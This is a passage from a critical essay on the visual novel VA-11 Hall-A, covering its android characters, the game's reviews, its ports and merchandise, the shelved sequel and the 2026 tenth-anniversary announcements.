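Still, her trade is more troubling than it looks. Miki has been active for only two years, so the self she has lost can't have existed for long. A fan club follows her everywhere, and her partner is her producer, whom she grew close to because they spent so much time together, so the people around her mostly know her through the role. Perhaps she has considered the loss and accepted it, but she can't judge well whether the trade was fair because she can't remember what she gave up.

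Dorothy handles the same problem better. She plays a daughter for Ingram and goes back to being Dorothy the next day, and she refuses parts that would leave her helpless. She only has trouble at home, where nobody has told her whether she is supposed to play a part. Miki doesn't separate herself from her role in this way, and doesn't want to.

Neither problem is unique to androids. An essay in First Person Scholar, an online magazine of game criticism, identifies a concern in the game with what workers receive in exchange for their emotional as well as their physical labour. Because customers pay her wages, Jill also does emotional labour, listening even to those she can barely stand. Damas and Ortiz treat the two Lilim as workers like her, with shifts, ambitions and bad days, whereas the rogue AIs in the city's street cleaners have no choice but to serve. The developers show much less interest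 in who profits from building workers.

Miki's ending takes place at her concert. If Jill gives her the tea and gets all her orders right, Miki hands Jill tickets and, in the epilogue, dedicates the opening song to her. The dedication is a small sign that Miki can still do something for one particular person as well as for her fans.

### Would a singing machine replace human singers?

Kill Screen's reviewer compared Miki to Hatsune Miku, a Japanese virtual singer with a synthesised voice, but pointed out that Miki exists in her world as a robot. Miki is an artist who performs and has opinions about performing. Damas saw that this raised a familiar question and answered it at the end of his post about her.

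He thinks Miki would not end human singing, just as a better writer would not stop him from writing. He concedes that the common science fiction story in which humans stagnate because machines do everything better has some logic and precedent, since automation advances by the day. But he thinks art is different because people create for reasons that vary from one person to the next, and he mentions *The Beginner's Guide*, Davey Wreden's game on this subject. He adds that creativity prompts more creativity.

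This is convincing as an argument about why people make things. Someone who sings because she loves singing loses nothing when Miki sings better, and may gain a song to imitate. Damas had felt this himself at the concert. He was long used to live music, and the concert reminded him how good it could be.

However, the argument doesn't establish that anyone will pay her, which is what "obsolete" usually refers to. A weaver may have had excellent reasons to weave after the power loom arrived. The comparison with a better writer also fails here, because one gifted writer can finish only so many books, which leaves work for others, whereas Miki belongs to a model class and a company could presumably build more singers like her. Damas and Ortiz needed sales and a publisher's advance to keep making their own game, so a reason to create would not have been enough for them either.

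The post includes a message from Adriana Figueroa, a human singer who worked on Miki's songs and said that the character resonated with her and inspired her. This is what Damas means by creativity prompting creativity. But Figueroa had the job because Miki is fictional, and a real Miki would have sung the songs herself.

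## Reviews, objections and the game's following, 2016 to 2026

Most critics liked *VA-11 Hall-A*, and they scored it somewhat higher on consoles than on computers. Metacritic, which averages critics' scores out of 100, gives the PC version 77, the PlayStation Vita version 82, and the PlayStation 4 and Switch versions 83 each. The difference doesn't show that the ports were better, because different outlets reviewed different versions, and by 2019 most reviewers probably knew they would spend more time reading than mixing drinks.

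Individual scores vary more than these averages do. Mike Cosimano of Destructoid gave the game 9 out of 10 and called it a "hallmark of excellence". GameRevolution gave it 4.5 out of 5, and Game Informer, Shacknews and Kill Screen all gave it the equivalent of 80 out of 100. Three outlets gave it lower scores: Nintendo Life (7 out of 10), Hardcore Gamer (3 out of 5) and PC Gamer's American edition (60 out of 100).

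### Is the bartending dull?

Katherine Cross, who reviewed the game for Game Developer, wrote that games like it "make magic out of the mundane". She liked Jill above all. Cross at first took her for "a slightly drowsy cipher", a blank hero for players to fill in with their own choices, but Jill turns out to be eloquent and well educated in science. Jill recites company-approved lines to customers, and her friends see through her when she bluffs. Cross thought that taking away the dialogue choices gave Jill room to be a character. She also thought the limits on what players can do suited a badly paid woman with no power over the corporations, since drinks are one of the few things Jill controls.

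Caty McCarthy made a similar case in Kill Screen. She wrote that the story "has heart" and compared the game to a good book, with the player in the back seat.

PC Gamer's reviewer thought the game was trying to do something interesting, but found that "playing it is boring". Kate Gray of Eurogamer also liked the premise but called the bartending "just boring", because the player has too little control for the mixing to feel creative. Their description is hard to dispute, since most orders only require the player to copy a recipe. Sin Vega of Rock, Paper, Shotgun, who enjoyed the game overall, disliked having to read the dialogue only a few lines at a time.

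Ortiz told The Verge that he wanted the drink mixing to "tease the player's mind into doing things out of the box", so that nobody would serve every order without question, like a machine. Dorothy's order on 24 December works this way, but even Cross found the system "a touch opaque". Players can put up to twenty parts of alcohol in a drink. A very strong drink has an obvious, immediate effect, but Cross had trouble telling where the smaller thresholds lay and wanted clearer cues.

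She wasn't much impressed by the money system either. If Jill can't afford the things she wants, she gets distracted at work, but the only effect is that the mixing screen no longer shows the last order, so a player who writes orders down can ignore the penalty.

Gray and PC Gamer's reviewer are right that the mixing is thin as a game, but Cross thought it made *VA-11 Hall-A* more interesting. She found the bartending meaningful because players make choices through the drinks they serve, and she held it up as an example to other games. Her first playthrough took ten hours. Players spend most of that time reading, so anyone who doesn't care for the conversations will find little else to do.

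### The women's talk about sex

PC Gamer's reviewer didn't enjoy the conversations, found much of the dialogue unrealistic, and wrote that the tone left a "strange, unpleasant lingering taste in your mouth". Other critics objected to the way the female characters talk about sex. Cross, who otherwise admired this side of the game, criticized the scenes in which women compare breast sizes.

She was willing to overlook them. She pointed out that the characters remark openly on sexism, and that the writing distinguishes between women who tease their friends and strangers who harass them. Most of the doubtful moments seemed to her more like satire than titillation.

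When Adi Robertson of The Verge raised the complaint, Ortiz replied that he and Damas had based these exchanges on their own conversations. In his experience, women had always been more open about such subjects than men. But he conceded that "we wrote ourselves into a corner by making the cast predominantly female".

The reply is weaker than the concession, because Ortiz can report only how women talk when he is there, and many of the scenes at the bar involve only women. The concession explains more. Most of the customers are women, so most of the dirty jokes come from women too, and the writers' habit of joking this way begins to look like a claim about how women behave. With more men at the bar, the same jokes would probably have drawn less attention.

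### What reviewers made of the Lilim

Reviewers wrote much less about the androids as persons than about the bartending or the sex. Cross lists "sex working robots" among the regulars, next to assassins, private detectives and pop stars, and counts the existential crises of AIs among the odd stories Jill hears. She adds that the characters talk at length about sex in a world with sentient AI, but doesn't discuss what such an AI is owed. McCarthy calls the game the story of "its people, its liliths, its sentient preserved-brains, its talking dogs". She gets the androids' name slightly wrong, but describes them as lost and finding their way like everyone else. Vega mentions manufactured pop stars as one of the current issues the game picks up. This is a fair reading of Miki, although it treats her mainly as a comment on human singers.

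Longer essays discussed the androids more, usually because of the androids' work. Vice examined how the game portrays sex work, Ana Valens asked how far Dorothy's programming explains her, and gamer_152 objected to Dorothy's childlike design. These subjects touch on personhood, but none of the three essays focuses mainly on whether Glitch City treats its androids justly.

Damas and Ortiz wanted this to some extent, since a reviewer who lists Dorothy among the regulars without comment has accepted her as part of society. But a reviewer who accepts her so easily also has little reason to wonder about the law on duplicates or the convicts in the delivery drones.

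The Japanese games magazine Famitsu described Dorothy in much the same way in its article for the game's tenth anniversary, *『VA-11 Hall-A』（ヴァルハラ）10周年* (2026). The article introduces her as an android prostitute and presents the contrast between her girlish looks and her filthy jokes as funny. It doesn't mention the objection to her design, but it calls the characters' regrets, worries and hopes universal and makes no exception for the androids.

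### Ports, crossovers and imitators

Sukeban Games released its remake of *Prologue* as a free update in February 2017. The Vita version, converted by Wolfgame, came out in North America on 14 November that year, in Japan two days later and in Europe in April 2018. The Japanese release mattered because the original PC version was only in English. Famitsu praises the care that went into the translation. The PlayStation 4 and Switch versions came out on 2 May 2019, and in Japan at the end of that month.

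In TouchArcade's *Sukeban Games 2024 Interview* (2024), Ortiz said he hadn't expected to sell more than 10,000 to 15,000 copies. He gave no sales figure but called the scale of the success "a little overwhelming" and said the studio was still recovering from some of its side effects. Fans have bought figures, shirts and soundtrack records. Ortiz has little say in this merchandise and mostly approves or rejects it after other people have made the hard choices. He had expected Stella to be the most popular character because animated images of her often went viral before the release.

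On 1 April 2018 the studio released *VA-11 Hall-A Kids!*, a joke visual novel that turns the characters into pupils at a Japanese high school. Jill, Dorothy and other characters also appeared in a crossover with *Girls' Frontline*, a Chinese mobile game about android soldiers. The hero of *Travis Strikes Again*, a game by the Japanese designer Goichi Suda (Suda51), can wear a *VA-11 Hall-A* T-shirt. Ortiz admires Suda and told TouchArcade that Suda had played his game, but he did not know whether Suda enjoyed it.

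Other developers have borrowed the idea of serving drinks to people with problems. The best-known example is *Coffee Talk*, in which the player is a barista. Famitsu describes it as one of many games made by people who were impressed by *VA-11 Hall-A*. *VA-11 Hall-A* also influenced *Saeko: Giantess Dating Sim*, which suggests that its following extends beyond games about bars and cafés.

### A sequel on hold

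Sukeban Games announced a sequel, *N1RV Ann-A*, in September 2018 and planned to release it in 2020. The story moves to an expensive bar on Saint Alicia, an artificial tourist island with a good deal of hidden crime. The new bartender, Sam, has an eight-year-old son and a faltering relationship with Leon, who works on the side as a yakuza, a Japanese gangster. Journalists who tried early versions noticed that the game used real cocktails instead of invented ones and gave players more freedom to mix drinks to suit the customer. Steve Tyminski of Shacknews also found new ways to react to customers besides changing their drinks. These changes would partly answer Gray's complaint.

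In December 2020 Damas announced that the studio was delaying the sequel indefinitely, and he took much of the blame. He had insisted on remaining the only programmer through major changes in his life, and progress was slow until another programmer rebuilt the game from scratch at the start of 2020. The team then disagreed about where the story should go, although Damas said they had settled the disagreement.

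By 2024 Ortiz was mostly making notes and drawings for the sequel while he worked on another project. He told TouchArcade that he liked to imagine the sequel as something other than a bartending game. He said development would pick up sharply after the other project if the "spark" was still there.

The other project is *.45 PARABELLUM BLOODHOUND*, an action game with graphics in the style of the first PlayStation. Ortiz says it began in 2019, though he said in 2024 that the current version was only about two years old. He worried that people who knew the studio for a visual novel would struggle with an action game, so he adapted the combat of *Parasite Eve*, an older Japanese game that mixes real-time movement with turn-based combat.

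A writer for the Japanese site Game Spark played a fifteen-minute demo at the Tokyo Game Show in September 2026 and explained how the combat works. Each attack uses up a gauge that refills over time. The player dodges enemies until the gauge is full, and then time stops while the player chooses the next attack. A second gauge powers special abilities, such as a turret that fires by itself.

The setting has also changed. After moving from Venezuela to Buenos Aires, Ortiz removed most or all of the scenery he had modelled on Hong Kong. He had been asking a Chinese friend to check the lettering on the billboards when he wondered why he was working so hard to get someone else's culture right. He now calls the style "South American Cyberpunk". In the demo, a mysterious girl called Ana keeps appearing to the heroine, Reila, and there is a corridor lined with televisions showing static. This closely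 resembles the way Anna appears to Jill, though the Game Spark article doesn't connect the two.

The studio first aimed for summer 2026, but by September it had moved the date to autumn, according to Saw (2026) in *45 Parabellum Bloodhound Playable at Tokyo Game Show*. Ortiz told Game Spark that month that the game was almost finished and the polishing nearly done. In late November, Wagner (2026), in *Why Sukeban Games is Ending Every Game Title with "Action"*, called the game the studio's third and the third with a title ending in "Action". His count seems to include *N1RV Ann-A*, which still has no release date.

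### The tenth anniversary

Sukeban Games announced an iOS version of *VA-11 Hall-A* on 21 June 2026, the game's tenth anniversary. Famitsu reported the next day that the port had been about 80% complete in 2018, before the studio put it aside. The studio changed its mind after seeing data that independent games had begun to do markedly better. It gave no release date. In 2024, Ortiz had told TouchArcade that he once tested an iPad version but didn't know what became of it, and that he might have failed to respond to an email.

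The same announcement promised a concert in Tokyo, a tie-in with an alcoholic drink, figures of Jill and Dorothy, a soft toy of Stella, and a new album that the studio also plans to add to the game. The plan to add the album is surprising because Ortiz had said in 2024 that he couldn't fix or update the game, as it uses an old version of GameMaker that doesn't work properly on modern Windows. The studio may have found a way around this.

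The Dorothy figure followed in August. Game Spark reports that it is about 22 centimetres tall and costs 8,800 yen, and mentions a second version with an alternative "skin" that changes her look. The dispute over her design evidently hasn't deterred manufacturers.

In April 2025, the publisher Lost In Cult announced *VA-11 Hall-A: Design Works*, a book about how Ortiz and Damas made the game, in the press release *Pour One Out for Glitch City* (2025). The book was to include concept art and commentary from the developers. The order page, *Time to mix drinks and change lives* (2025), lists Ashley Schofield as the author, a length of more than 200 pages and a price of £49.99 for the standard edition. Lost In Cult planned to ship it in the second quarter of 2026.

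A concert of Michael Kelly's soundtrack for the game will take place on 24 December 2026 at Shinjuku ReNY in Tokyo. RPG Site reported in September that LaiD Back Gorilla, a Japanese group that specialises in game music, will play close to 90 minutes of new arrangements.
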